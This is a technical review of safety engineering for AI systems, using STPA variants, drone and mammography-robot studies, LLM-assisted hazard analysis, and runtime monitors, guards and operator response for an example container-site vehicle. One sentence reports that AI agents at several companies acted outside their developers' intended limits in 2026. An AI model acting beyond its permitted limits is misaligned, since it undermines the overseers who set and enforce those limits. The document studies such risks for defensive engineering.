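*From Silos to Systems* presents PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), an adaptation of STPA based on experience with three medical and creative systems. PHASE keeps STPA's steps but broadens what counts as a loss and who or what counts as a controller.

The three case studies produced nine control diagrams and 14 losses. Only two of the losses were death or injury; seven concerned performance, including lost time, money and reputation, and five were social harms such as a loss of privacy or creativity. The longer list includes harms that a conventional safety analysis would omit, but it also makes the third step harder, because an analyst can calculate when braking is too late but has no comparable limit for "loss of creativity".

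In PHASE, a component can also change roles. The sepsis warning normally gives feedback to a physician, who decides whether to order a blood test. If the hospital requires physicians to act on every alert, the warning system effectively controls the physician, even though its software hasn't changed. An analyst who drew only the first arrangement would then wrongly count the physician's judgment as a safeguard.

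The unsafe control actions fell into three broad groups. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor decisions or misuse, such as a data team choosing the wrong clinical variables. The rest came from bad coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements or having no time to meet them before a launch. With these groups in the diagram, an analyst can trace a misdiagnosis to missing data, inadequate training of the model, or a clinician who misunderstood the alert. The model could do well on an accuracy test even if clinicians regularly misread its alerts.

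PHASE adds another kind of loss scenario, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change. The paper calls this class unique to AI, which seems too strong. When the manager raised the vehicle's speed to 4 m/s, the scanner's fixed limit did not keep up, and no AI was involved. Retraining does make such changes more frequent and harder to inspect.

### A drone that learned by trial and error

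Some AI components issue commands themselves. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts itself to increase that reward. If a drone learns to fly this way, its network may turn sensor readings directly into control signals, with no separate "avoid the tree" command for an analyst to examine.

Senczyszyn and colleagues get around this by dividing the mission into phases and treating the purpose of each phase as a command. They trained a simulated drone for 20 million steps to carry a package through a forest, and divided the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they wrote four unsafe control actions, one for each of STPA's types. Then they looked for loss scenarios by flying the drone past obstacles, whereas an analyst using ordinary STPA would derive them from the diagram.

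| Wind speed | Flights that avoided the obstacle and reached the target |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air, replacing a single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90 per cent. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They list these manoeuvres under wrong duration, although strength and duration are different properties. Analysts would do well to add strength as a separate prompt for commands that can take any value.

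Senczyszyn and colleagues had defined coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle as a hazard. In still air with a single tree, every flight reached the target, but the drone still came closer than that. This is the most useful result, because a tester who counted only arrivals would have missed the hazard. The finding that wind makes flying harder is less useful because it requires no hazard analysis.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if conditions otherwise match its training, which contradicts their own definition of a hazard. The samples are also small. If each percentage represents 20 flights, as the baseline did, then at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent after 20 successes and 22 per cent after 19.

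The last part of the method uses the hazards to improve training. The researchers added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later publication. The evidence so far supports using RL-STPA to find weaknesses in a trained controller, but does not yet show that it helps remove them.

### Two techniques on a mammography robot

The most detailed of these studies is *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, in which Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied both STPA and a guideword method to the design of MammoBot. This prototype uses two robotic arms to support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions a breast X-ray requires. Radiographers can't hold the patient during the exposure because of the radiation.

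The team first drew the whole procedure as a flow chart, with help from clinicians, roboticists and people with spinal injuries. It then applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to 18 actions and decisions in the chart. SHARD's five guidewords are omission, commission, early, late and value. The team identified 77 deviations and rated 33 of them as high hazards. For example, the arms might begin to move before the system has confirmed the patient's posture.

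The team used STPA only for commands and actions by people. They identified 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated high, and seven common user errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. Even if the robot works correctly, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

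Stefanakos and colleagues then recorded which technique had led to each change in the requirements.

| Change | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements made stricter (19) | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements (8) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SHARD alone led to a rule that no single user action may start a movement, trigger an X-ray or release the patient, and to a waiting period after each change of posture. STPA alone led to rules that the robot must show when its automatic decisions are provisional and that patients must confirm they have understood critical instructions. Both techniques led to a rule that the X-ray must stay locked until the patient, the arms and the radiographer are all ready.

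The table doesn't show which technique is better, because the team had left technical faults to SHARD and human actions to STPA. The two techniques use nearly the same prompts. Omission corresponds to a command not given, commission to one given when it shouldn't be, and early and late to wrong timing. Only the prompts for value and duration differ. Much of the difference in the results therefore probably comes from what the team applied each technique to. Whichever list of prompts a team prefers, it has to apply them to the radiographer and the patient as well as the robot.

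The same team also used the techniques one after the other, on a model of the procedure rather than a robot in clinical use. Stefanakos and colleagues describe the requirements as input to later testing and do not claim that these requirements guarantee safety.

### Language models as assistants

STPA takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes giving part of it to a language model, with people checking the important steps. The paper tries this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

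Some of the results were useful. One hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without such a systematic analysis. Later steps showed that their plan for monitoring the chatbot included a dashboard but nothing to make sure an operator looked at it.

Other entries would fail the handbook's tests. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard, so the analyst still has to identify the dangerous state the dashboard would prevent. The best entries can also be hard to find in a long list. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards and acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They wrote a position paper and did not measure how many of the generated hazards were correct.

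*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects other researchers' measurements of how well language models perform hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64 per cent of a language model's responses to hazard analysis questions. Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) used ChatGPT-4 for STPA, and about half of the unsafe control actions it generated needed expert correction. S. Qi and colleagues (2025) tested four models on HAZOP and judged only 19 to 37 per cent of the resulting scenarios valid.

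Developers have since released much stronger models, so current error rates may well be lower. A more lasting problem is that all three figures measure the quality of the models' output, not the share of real hazards the models found. A model could write ten flawless entries about the brake command and omit the forklift behind the vehicle. The radiotherapy planning study described earlier doesn't report the share of hazards found either.

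Siddique's main concern is what happens to the human analyst who starts from a model's draft. Let *m* be the share of hazards that the model finds and *h* the share that an unaided analyst would find. When reviewing a draft, the analyst keeps only a fraction *r* of the ability to find what the model missed. Together they find

*Q* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*rh*.

Siddique sets *m* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85, and obtains an *r* of about 0.1 by multiplying four effects: the draft narrows the analyst's view, checking it takes time away from searching, the analyst doubts any finding that the model lacks, and managers shorten the deadline. *Q* is then 0.68, well below the 0.85 the analyst would have achieved alone. If the analyst works first and the model then looks for gaps, a similar calculation gives 0.90.

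These numbers are assumptions, as Siddique acknowledges, and the first result depends heavily on *r*. With the same *m* and *h*, starting from a draft does no harm if the analyst keeps about two thirds of the ability to find other hazards. It also does no harm if the model is as good as the analyst. A field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, gives some support for the direction of the effect. AI assistance lowered the consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities, although that work was not hazard analysis.

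While nobody has measured *r*, doing the analysis before consulting the model is a precaution that takes little effort. An analyst of the example vehicle could complete the four rows for the brake command, then ask the model for contexts that the table omits. The reviewer should ask which came first, because the finished table doesn't show the order.

### Frequency, judgment and accidents

An STPA gives no probabilities. The analyst assumes the worst case, so the list gives equal weight to the worker behind the trolley and the forklift behind the vehicle. This helps early in a project, when any estimate would be a guess and a team might dismiss an odd combination as too unlikely. But an owner who can afford only new training images or a sensor at the back of the vehicle, not both, can't use the list to choose between them.

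That decision requires counts from the site. Suppose workers push trolleys across the path in 1 per cent of the 20,000 encounters a year, and the detector misses half of them. The site would depend on the scanner alone 100 times a year. If a false alarm happens while a forklift is close twice a year, the money should probably go to the images first, unless the scanner is very reliable or a forklift collision would be far more severe. STPA identifies which events to count, but the analyst has to get the numbers from tests, site records or a fault tree.

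The results also depend on who does the analysis. *From Silos to Systems* acknowledges that analysts' values and assumptions affect the outcome, and that a careless analyst can leave people and organisations out of the diagram. It also points out that commands and feedback poorly describe a group that decides together. Fault tree analysis, like STPA, depends on the analyst. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, and regards such disagreement as legitimate. *From Silos to Systems* recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists.

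Agreement between analysts still wouldn't show that they had found the hazards that matter. Their list has to be compared with an independent record of what went wrong, and few such comparisons exist. Accidents are the most convincing record, but analysts who already know about an accident can easily draw a diagram that leads to it, so a fair test would use a list they completed before the system entered service. According to Siddique, companies usually keep their incident databases closed because of liability and intellectual property, so outside researchers can seldom make the comparison. A site owner can make it on a small scale by keeping the original, dated list and checking after each near miss whether the list contained both the command and the context.

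## Setting safety boundaries and monitoring them

The vehicle must never move towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance. A device can enforce that constraint as written only if it can tell which objects are people. An engineer therefore has to translate it into limits on quantities that a device can measure, such as speed and distance. The vehicle also needs monitors that react before it reaches a limit, because braking takes time.

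### Three regions

Adelard describes the limits as the edges of three regions. The *safe region* contains the conditions and settings in which the system stays safe, and is derived from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis. The *effective region* contains those in which the system does its job well, according to the supplier's specifications and tests. The *operational envelope* is the range in which the owner expects the system to run, and should lie inside both other regions. The table gives invented values for the container site.

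| Region | Who sets it | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe region | The safety analysts and the designers | Hazard analysis and braking tests | Up to 3.4 m/s, if the scanner stops the vehicle for anything within 3 m |
| Effective region | The supplier | Specifications and detector tests | People 2 to 15 m away, in daylight or under lamps like those in the tests |
| Operational envelope | The site owner, with the designers | Planned routes, shifts and speeds | Up to 3 m/s on marked routes, from 6 am to 10 pm |

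With the brakes assumed earlier, the vehicle needs just under 3 m to stop from 3.4 m/s, so the scanner can prevent a collision with a stationary object. At 4 m/s it needs almost 3.9 m, which is too far for the scanner to prevent one. The detector may still recognise people well at that speed, in which case the vehicle would be inside the effective region but outside the safe one. Conversely, the vehicle would be safe in an empty, fenced yard at midnight even if the detector could recognise almost nothing.

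The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and light. A narrower domain makes assurance easier. Bloomfield and Rushby note that self-driving cars have an easier task on freeways than on city streets. But a car designed only for freeways has to recognise when it has left one, and that recognition needs assurance too.

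### Gaps in the effective region

A supplier's data sheet might give the effective region as a few simple ranges, such as 2 to 15 m. Adelard warns that the real region is less regular, and that a learned component can still fail inside it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector built for Europe to explain where the gaps come from. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, so nobody promised that the detector would recognise it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it because too few training images show it. It may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

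On the container site, no training image shows a hooded rain cape. Once somebody notices this gap in the data, the supplier can probably close it with more images. It is harder to explain why the detector finds a worker at five and six metres but misses the same worker at five and a half, and more images might shift the failure elsewhere instead of fixing it.

Tests cannot map all the gaps. Suppose the supplier divides light, rain, distance, clothing and posture into four levels each, which gives 1,024 combinations. By the rule used earlier, showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take more than 150 years on the site. Even then, a gap could cover only part of one combination and be missed.

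### Turning a hazard into a limit

The scanner can enforce a version of the constraint because its rule applies to any object, not just people. The designers must still tie the speed to the scanner's 3 m limit so that a manager with a backlog cannot raise one without the other. The table lists four ways to enforce a limit.

| Kind of limit | Example on the site | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
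| Bound on an output | Conventional software reduces any speed request above 3 m/s to 3 m/s | Someone shortens the scanner's range and leaves the bound unchanged |
| Physical constraint | The motor cannot drive the vehicle faster than 3 m/s | The vehicle rolls faster down a ramp |
| Restricted area | A positioning system stops the vehicle before it leaves its yard | The position is wrong or out of date |
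| Check before use | A conventional program rejects any route through a closed crossing | The map doesn't show that the crossing is closed |

A *geofence* is a restricted area enforced by location tracking. The vehicle has to start braking well inside the fence. At 3 m/s it needs 2.4 m to stop. If the measured position can be wrong by 1 m and updates once a second, the vehicle needs another 1 m for the error and 3 m for the distance it covers between updates, for a total margin of 6.4 m. In a yard 40 m wide, leaving this margin on each side gives a usable strip of about 27 m. At 1.5 m/s the margin shrinks to 3.3 m and the strip widens to about 33 m.

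An engineer also has to test whether a restriction holds, because AI agents at more than one company acted outside their developers' intended limits in 2026.

Checking an output before use suits tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Adelard mentions modelling an AI-generated design, or testing a planned sequence of actions on a *digital twin*, a simulation of the real plant. Using AI may then be justifiable even if most of its proposals fail, provided the evaluation can identify the good ones.

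That proviso becomes harder to meet as the proposals get worse. If 100 of 10,000 proposed routes are safe, a checking program that accepts all of those and 1 per cent of the unsafe ones will accept 100 safe routes and 99 unsafe ones. Almost half the accepted routes would then be dangerous, even though the checker is right 99 per cent of the time. Checking also takes time, which is not available when a vehicle is approaching a worker.

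### When every output is safe

In the simplest case Adelard describes, the system is safe whatever the AI component does, so nobody has to detect wrong outputs. Suppose a learned program chooses the vehicle's cruising speed to save battery power, and conventional software keeps that speed between 1 and 3 m/s. Stopping distance rises with speed, so showing that the vehicle can stop in time from 3 m/s also covers every lower speed.

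If the program controls more than one setting, the engineer has to examine the combinations. Suppose it can also set the distance at which the scanner stops the vehicle, anywhere from 1 to 3 m. A speed of 3 m/s and a distance of 1 m can each be safe with some values of the other setting, but they are dangerous together because the vehicle needs 2.4 m to stop at 3 m/s.

This kind of argument doesn't apply to the person detector. The detector has few possible outputs, but one of them, "no person", lets the vehicle drive on, which is unsafe whenever someone is there.

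Proving that the bounds keep the system safe does not justify using AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same bounds. The owner would still have to show that the learned program is better than a conventional one.

Plans of action are much harder to check. If a program chooses one of five actions every second, it has about 95 trillion possible plans for the next 20 seconds. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need three years to check them all. The larger problem is that a plan's safety depends on what the workers do while the vehicle carries it out. Passing a group of workers at walking pace may be safe if they stand still and dangerous if one of them steps back, so the engineer can't label the plan safe in advance.

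A proof can sometimes cover positions instead of plans. If an enclosed yard contains no people and nothing that the vehicle could damage, every position in it is safe, and so is every sequence of those positions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check that the aircraft is inside the block, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the AI starts to steer the aircraft out of it.

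The argument fails once a worker has to enter the yard, because safety then depends on where the worker is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for ways to change the concept before accepting that difficulty. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus could run on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic.

### Three kinds of monitor

If some outputs are unsafe, the system needs to detect problems while it is running. Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they watch. The thresholds and responses in the table are invented.

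| Monitor | What it measures | Threshold | Response | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings and the inputs | Light at a crossing falls below 50 lux | Slow to 1 m/s | A dark patch between the light meters |
| Health | The AI component's internal state | The detector's internal values differ too much from those on its training images | Slow down and alert the remote operator | An error that leaves the internal values looking normal |
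| Behaviour | The outputs and the system's actions | A reported person vanishes in the middle of the image | Brake, and hold the brakes for 2 seconds | A person whom the detector never reported |

Adelard acknowledges that the categories overlap. A geofence, for example, limits what the vehicle does and also keeps it in surroundings its designers prepared it for.

Every monitor needs to trigger a response that makes the vehicle safer. A conventional backup can rarely do the AI component's whole job, so the response is usually to enter a safe state or hand over control to a person. Slowing down is often better than stopping, because a forklift behind the vehicle can hit it if it stops hard.

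The monitor also uses some of the available time. At 3 m/s, the machine travels 0.3 m for each tenth of a second the monitor spends computing. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on one class of monitor report running times, and even fewer consider the longest time a check could take. A designer needs this figure to set the braking distance.

### What counts as enough light

An environment monitor checks whether the system is still within its ODD. Adelard uses lighting as an example of a condition that may be infeasible to check automatically with current technology, even though "enough light" sounds easy to check.

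A threshold on the average brightness of the camera image can miss a worker who is in shadow or backlit. Suppose the image has a million pixels and a distant worker covers 5,000 of them. If the worker walks into a shadow and those pixels darken from 100 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the average falls by less than half a point, which is too little for any practical threshold to catch. With a low sun behind the worker, the image may be bright overall while the worker is a black shape.

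A light meter on the vehicle measures the light at the vehicle, not on a worker 10 m away. Even a meter beside the worker would not be enough, because the light the detector needs depends on the worker's clothing and the background. The detector needs more light to find a worker in a grey jacket in front of a grey container than one in an orange vest. The designer wants to know whether there is enough light for this detector to find this person, but a program that could always determine that would be a better detector than the one it monitors.

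One solution is to choose a stricter condition that a device can measure. The owner could install lamps at every crossing, check that each draws its normal current, and let the vehicle cross only when all of them do. This rule prevents some crossings where the detector would have worked. The current check also can't detect when a parked truck blocks a lamp's light.

Designers can also alter the input, for example by raising the contrast of dark images. The supplier should then repeat the detector's tests with the altered images, since they differ from the images in the original tests.

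The strictest option is to accept only inputs that someone has already tested. Adelard notes that this would give up much of the benefit of AI, which comes from handling cases that nobody has tested. A camera on a working site almost never takes exactly the same picture twice.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* is an attempt to recognize unfamiliar inputs without listing the conditions. In one common method, a program runs each training image through the detector and stores the resulting internal values. During operation, it computes these values for each new image and measures their distance from the fifth-nearest stored example. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program reports the image as unfamiliar.

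Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a study of laser data, reports that earlier methods gave false alarms by marking tree trunks in forests as unknown objects.

An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily unsafe. Hodge and colleagues cite the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, a monitor may raise an alarm even though the colour is irrelevant to the task. Conversely, the detector can miss a person in a familiar scene. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore calls out-of-distribution detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

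Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how rough the proxy is for a person detector. They also built a monitor that predicts missed people directly by comparing the detector's internal values with those of a second network, which other researchers had trained on a broad range of images. Zimmermann and colleagues trained the comparison on photographs labelled by whether the detector had found everyone in them. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had missed nobody, then counted the people found in the accepted images.

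| Monitor | People found in ordinary photographs | People found in rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three out-of-distribution methods | 65.1 to 65.5% | 67.3 to 68.3% |
| The new monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photographs, the out-of-distribution methods were barely better than no monitor. The new monitor reduced the share of missed people in accepted images by more than half, but the detector still missed more than one person in seven. These rates do not predict performance at the container site, because the photographs come from a general collection and a badly placed bounding box counted as a miss.

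Most of the advantage disappeared in bad weather, when a warning would be most useful. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85 per cent for unfamiliar kinds of image too, but their results average 34.2 per cent over six kinds, including cartoons and sketches, compared with 29.1 per cent without a monitor. The monitor also has to run a second large network, which causes a delay. Zimmermann and colleagues leave this problem for future work and suggest checking only some frames. If the vehicle checked one frame every half second, it could travel 1.5 m between checks.

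The results in *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) look better, but its method cannot help if the detector misses a worker, because it examines only objects that the detector has reported. It uses a large image model to confirm each of these objects. With the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of the familiar objects, it wrongly accepted 6.56 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The detector's own errors, such as the wrong class, accounted for 4.73 of the 5 percentage points of rejected familiar objects, so most of these rejections were useful.

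Readers who compare such figures also need to check what each paper means by "false positive". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positives, so a false-positive rate of 10 per cent means that the monitor misses 10 per cent of unfamiliar inputs when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats anomalies as the positives, so the same rate means that the monitor raises an alarm for 10 per cent of normal inputs when it catches 95 per cent of anomalies. On a site with 20,000 mostly normal encounters a year, that would be about 2,000 false alarms.

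An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between detections in the same image. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applied a single threshold to all detections and found that the false-alarm rate varied widely with an object's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. The vehicle could get frequent false alarms about distant people and hardly any warnings about near ones, or the reverse, while the overall rate looked acceptable.

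Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is high when misses are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, or 20 a year, and that a monitor catches half of these misses. If the monitor judges each encounter once, it raises 10 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones a year, or roughly three alarms a day. A remote operator who sees a hundred false alarms for each correct one might stop looking closely.

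Adelard concludes that designers should not currently rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors, and should explore the consequences of such errors in the hazard analysis. The weather results support that advice. These monitors can still provide useful warnings, but the safety case should not depend on them to catch any particular miss.

### Why confidence is not a probability

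The simplest health monitor uses the model's own confidence score. A classifier usually computes a raw number for each possible answer and converts these into scores that add up to one. If the raw numbers are *a* for "person" and *b* for "no person", the score for "person" is

*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, the score is 0.98. If a developer doubles all the raw numbers, the score rises to 0.9997. The model still gives the same answer for every image, so it makes the same mistakes, and at least one of the two scores must be wrong as a probability.

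Developers can adjust the scale until the scores match the model's accuracy on a test set. The model is then right, on average, on 98 per cent of the test images with a score of 0.98. But if nine tenths of those images show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes, and the model is right on 99 per cent of the daylight images, it is right on only 89 per cent of the night images. Its error rate at the same score is then eleven times as high at night as by day.

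Adelard describes other ways to obtain a confidence value, such as training the model to produce one or testing whether the output stays the same when the input is slightly altered. Such testing can reveal when a detector's output is sensitive to small changes, but not when the detector misses the same worker in every altered image. Adelard advises against using any of these values in reliability calculations.

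The vehicle poses a more basic difficulty. An object detector typically scores only the objects it reports, so when it misses a worker, there is no low score to signal the miss.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, that distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer even though the features the model should rely on are absent. The proposed monitor checks for those features and discards the answer if they are missing. Someone first has to identify the right features, which is easier for a runway than for people in all kinds of postures and clothing.

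### Watching what the system does

A behaviour monitor checks outputs and actions against rules that can be applied without knowing the right answer. No worker runs at 15 m/s, so a reported position that implies such a speed must be wrong. A worker also can't disappear from an open yard between two frames. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor for object detectors that looks for abnormal sizes and positions, changing labels and vanishing objects. The paper groups these signs with other methods for anticipating a model's errors.

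In Tempe, such a monitor could have made the car slow down when the pedestrian's label kept changing, whatever the correct label was. This rule is easy to write after the accident, though, and a designer would have to find out how often labels change when nothing is wrong.

Setting the threshold involves the same compromise as waiting for several images to agree before braking. No consistency rule can catch a steady miss, because a detector that reports an empty path in every frame is consistent. An independent sensor such as the scanner can catch such a miss, but it helps less the more often the two devices fail together.

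### A shared cause

Suppose again that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of the 20,000 people it encounters each year, or 20 people. If the scanner independently catches 99 per cent of these misses, 0.2 a year remain, or one every five years. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the misses have a cause that also blinds the scanner, such as heavy rain. The scanner catches none of those 2 misses and 99 per cent of the other 18, so 2.18 remain:

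2 + 18 × 0.01 = 2.18.

That is one person about every five and a half months whom neither device detected in time, almost eleven times as many as the independent calculation gave. Not all of them would be hurt, and whether the owner may accept the remaining risk is a separate decision.

| Situation | Misses by both devices per year |
|---|---|
| The devices fail independently | 0.2 |
| 10% of the detector's misses share a cause with the scanner | 2.18 |
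| The same, but a better scanner catches 99.9% of the other misses | 2.02 |
| The same as in the second row, but the vehicle stops in the heavy rain that causes half of the shared misses | 1.18 |

Buying the better scanner would barely help, while a cheap rain gauge would remove almost half of the remaining misses. In general, if the detector misses *M* people a year, a fraction *s* of the misses share a cause, and the scanner overlooks a fraction *q* of the rest, the number that remain is

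*M*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

With *q* at 1 per cent, the shared misses outnumber the others once *s* exceeds about 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *s* is below 1 per cent, the owner would need to record the scanner catching about 300 detector misses in a row. At 20 misses a year, that takes 15 years. Showing that *s* is below 10 per cent takes only about 30 misses, or 18 months.

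These figures are consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no feasible test can validate full independence, although testing can support modest confidence in it and reveal signs of dependence. They also doubt that difficult cases become rare enough to ignore, because some scenes are hard to interpret with any sensor. An analyst should therefore look directly for shared causes, such as the bracket that holds both the camera and the scanner.

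### Layers and the price of tight limits

Writers on AI often call all these limits "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on the subject, asks whether that view is too simple and how safety engineering could supply more specific ways to control risk. On the container site, "guardrail" would cover both a speed limit built into the motor and a program that checks the detector's reports for people in the path, but only the speed limit still works when the detector misses someone.

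Bloomfield and Rushby make this distinction central. They call a system *assuredly guarded* if conventional, well-understood equipment can check and enforce its safety without using AI to perceive the surroundings or to act. If the guard itself depends on AI, they call the system *unassuredly guarded*. Even if a guard's rules about braking distances are correct, it won't detect a worker the main system misses if both rely on the same detector.

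But conventional guards can be crude. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. On the container site, a scanner that covers only the area ahead would not protect someone standing beside a turning vehicle. Frequent emergency stops also cause delays and can endanger the traffic behind.

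They propose layers of protection like those in nuclear power plants. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if a safety limit is exceeded. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

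For the vehicle, the camera detector could be the lowest layer and the scanner's emergency stop the highest. Between them, the designers could add a second learned system that slows the vehicle for any object ahead, without distinguishing people from pallets. If this reduced emergency stops from ten a day to two, the safety case would claim only that the added layer makes emergency stops less frequent. A few weeks of operation could support that claim, whereas no practical test could show that the layer never misses a person.

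Each layer can also interfere with the others. If the main system correctly classifies a flattened cardboard box as safe to drive over, the scanner may still detect it as an obstacle and brake hard. Designers have to plan the layers together so that the main system avoids manoeuvres that would trigger the emergency stop.

Tighter limits make a system easier to monitor but less useful. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for many kinds of AI, designers can restrict the AI's performance or switch to a traditional system at a safety threshold, though either measure reduces what the AI can do.

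Limiting the vehicle's speed only near the crossings, where most people walk, causes a fifth of the delay of limiting it for the whole trip. A 1 km trip takes 333 seconds at 3 m/s and twice as long at 1.5 m/s. If the vehicle slows to 1.5 m/s only on the 200 m nearest to the crossings, the trip takes 400 seconds, or 20 per cent longer. The stopping distance near the crossings still falls from 2.4 m to about 0.8 m.

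Bloomfield and Rushby propose extending this idea to the guards by dividing the ODD into *micro-ODDs*, each with a conventional guard designed for it. On the container site, the scanner could use its full 3 m range in the open yard and a shorter range in a narrow aisle, where the vehicle moves at 1.5 m/s and the full range would make it stop for every shelf. But the device that switches between the ranges also affects safety. If it wrongly selects the shorter range in the yard, the vehicle could travel at 3 m/s with a range that is safe only at 1.5 m/s. The designers can prevent this by linking the settings so that choosing the shorter range also imposes the lower speed.

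## Using operators as a safeguard

When a monitor on the vehicle raises an alarm, the remote operator often has to deal with it. A person may recognise a worker in a rain cape even if none of the AI's training images showed one. A conventional program rarely can, so a human commonly has to watch the AI.

The operator can also create hazards. An operator who releases a stopped vehicle too early may send it towards a worker. Adelard also warns that an AI can reach its goal in an unusual way that looks like a failure. An operator who sees the vehicle take an odd but safe detour around an oil spill may stop it halfway and leave it blocking an emergency exit. The analyst should therefore examine the operator's commands as closely as the vehicle's.

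### From noticing a problem to correcting it

Adelard divides the handling of an error into steps. *Problem detection* is suspecting that something may be wrong, and *error detection* is realising that there is an error. *Error explanation* means locating the error and identifying its causes. *Error control* stops the error from doing more harm, and *error correction* changes the system so that the error does not happen again. The table applies these steps to an invented example in which the detector misses a worker. The operator's screen shows a box around each person the detector has found.

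| Step | What people must see | What they must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | A worker on the video | Where workers cross | A second or two |
| Detecting the error | No box around the worker | That a missing box doesn't mean a clear path | The same second or two |
| Controlling it | A stop button, and a sign that the vehicle is slowing | Whether a forklift is close behind | Until the vehicle reaches the worker |
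| Explaining it | The stored images and the detector's outputs | How such detectors tend to fail | Days, with the vehicle parked |
| Correcting it | Test results for the retrained detector | Whether it still finds the people it found before | Weeks |

Adelard lists explanation before control. That order suits a slow fault, such as a bias that shows up in monthly records, but the operator of a moving vehicle has to stop it first and investigate later. Some of those stops will prove unnecessary, but Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they see a need, even if an investigation then finds no fault. A manager who counts unnecessary stops against operators would discourage them from challenging the system.

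The person who notices a problem may also have to tell someone else who can act on it, which Adelard calls *indication*. Suppose the night operator stops the vehicle three times in a week because it missed a worker, but has nobody to report the misses to. The operator has controlled the error each time, but nobody has begun to correct it.

### How long the operator has

Suppose that the detector and the scanner both miss a worker who is standing in the vehicle's path. The worker first becomes visible to the camera when the vehicle is 15 m away and travelling at 3 m/s. The operator's stop command brakes at 2 m/s², more gently than the emergency brakes, to protect anyone following. If 4 seconds pass before the brakes take hold, the vehicle travels

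3 × 4 + 3²/(2 × 2) = 12 + 2.25 = 14.25 m

and stops 0.75 m short of the worker. One more second makes the distance 17.25 m. In that case the vehicle covers the whole 15 m before the brakes act, so it hits the worker at full speed.

For a worker at distance *d*, a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, the longest delay that still avoids a collision is

*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*),

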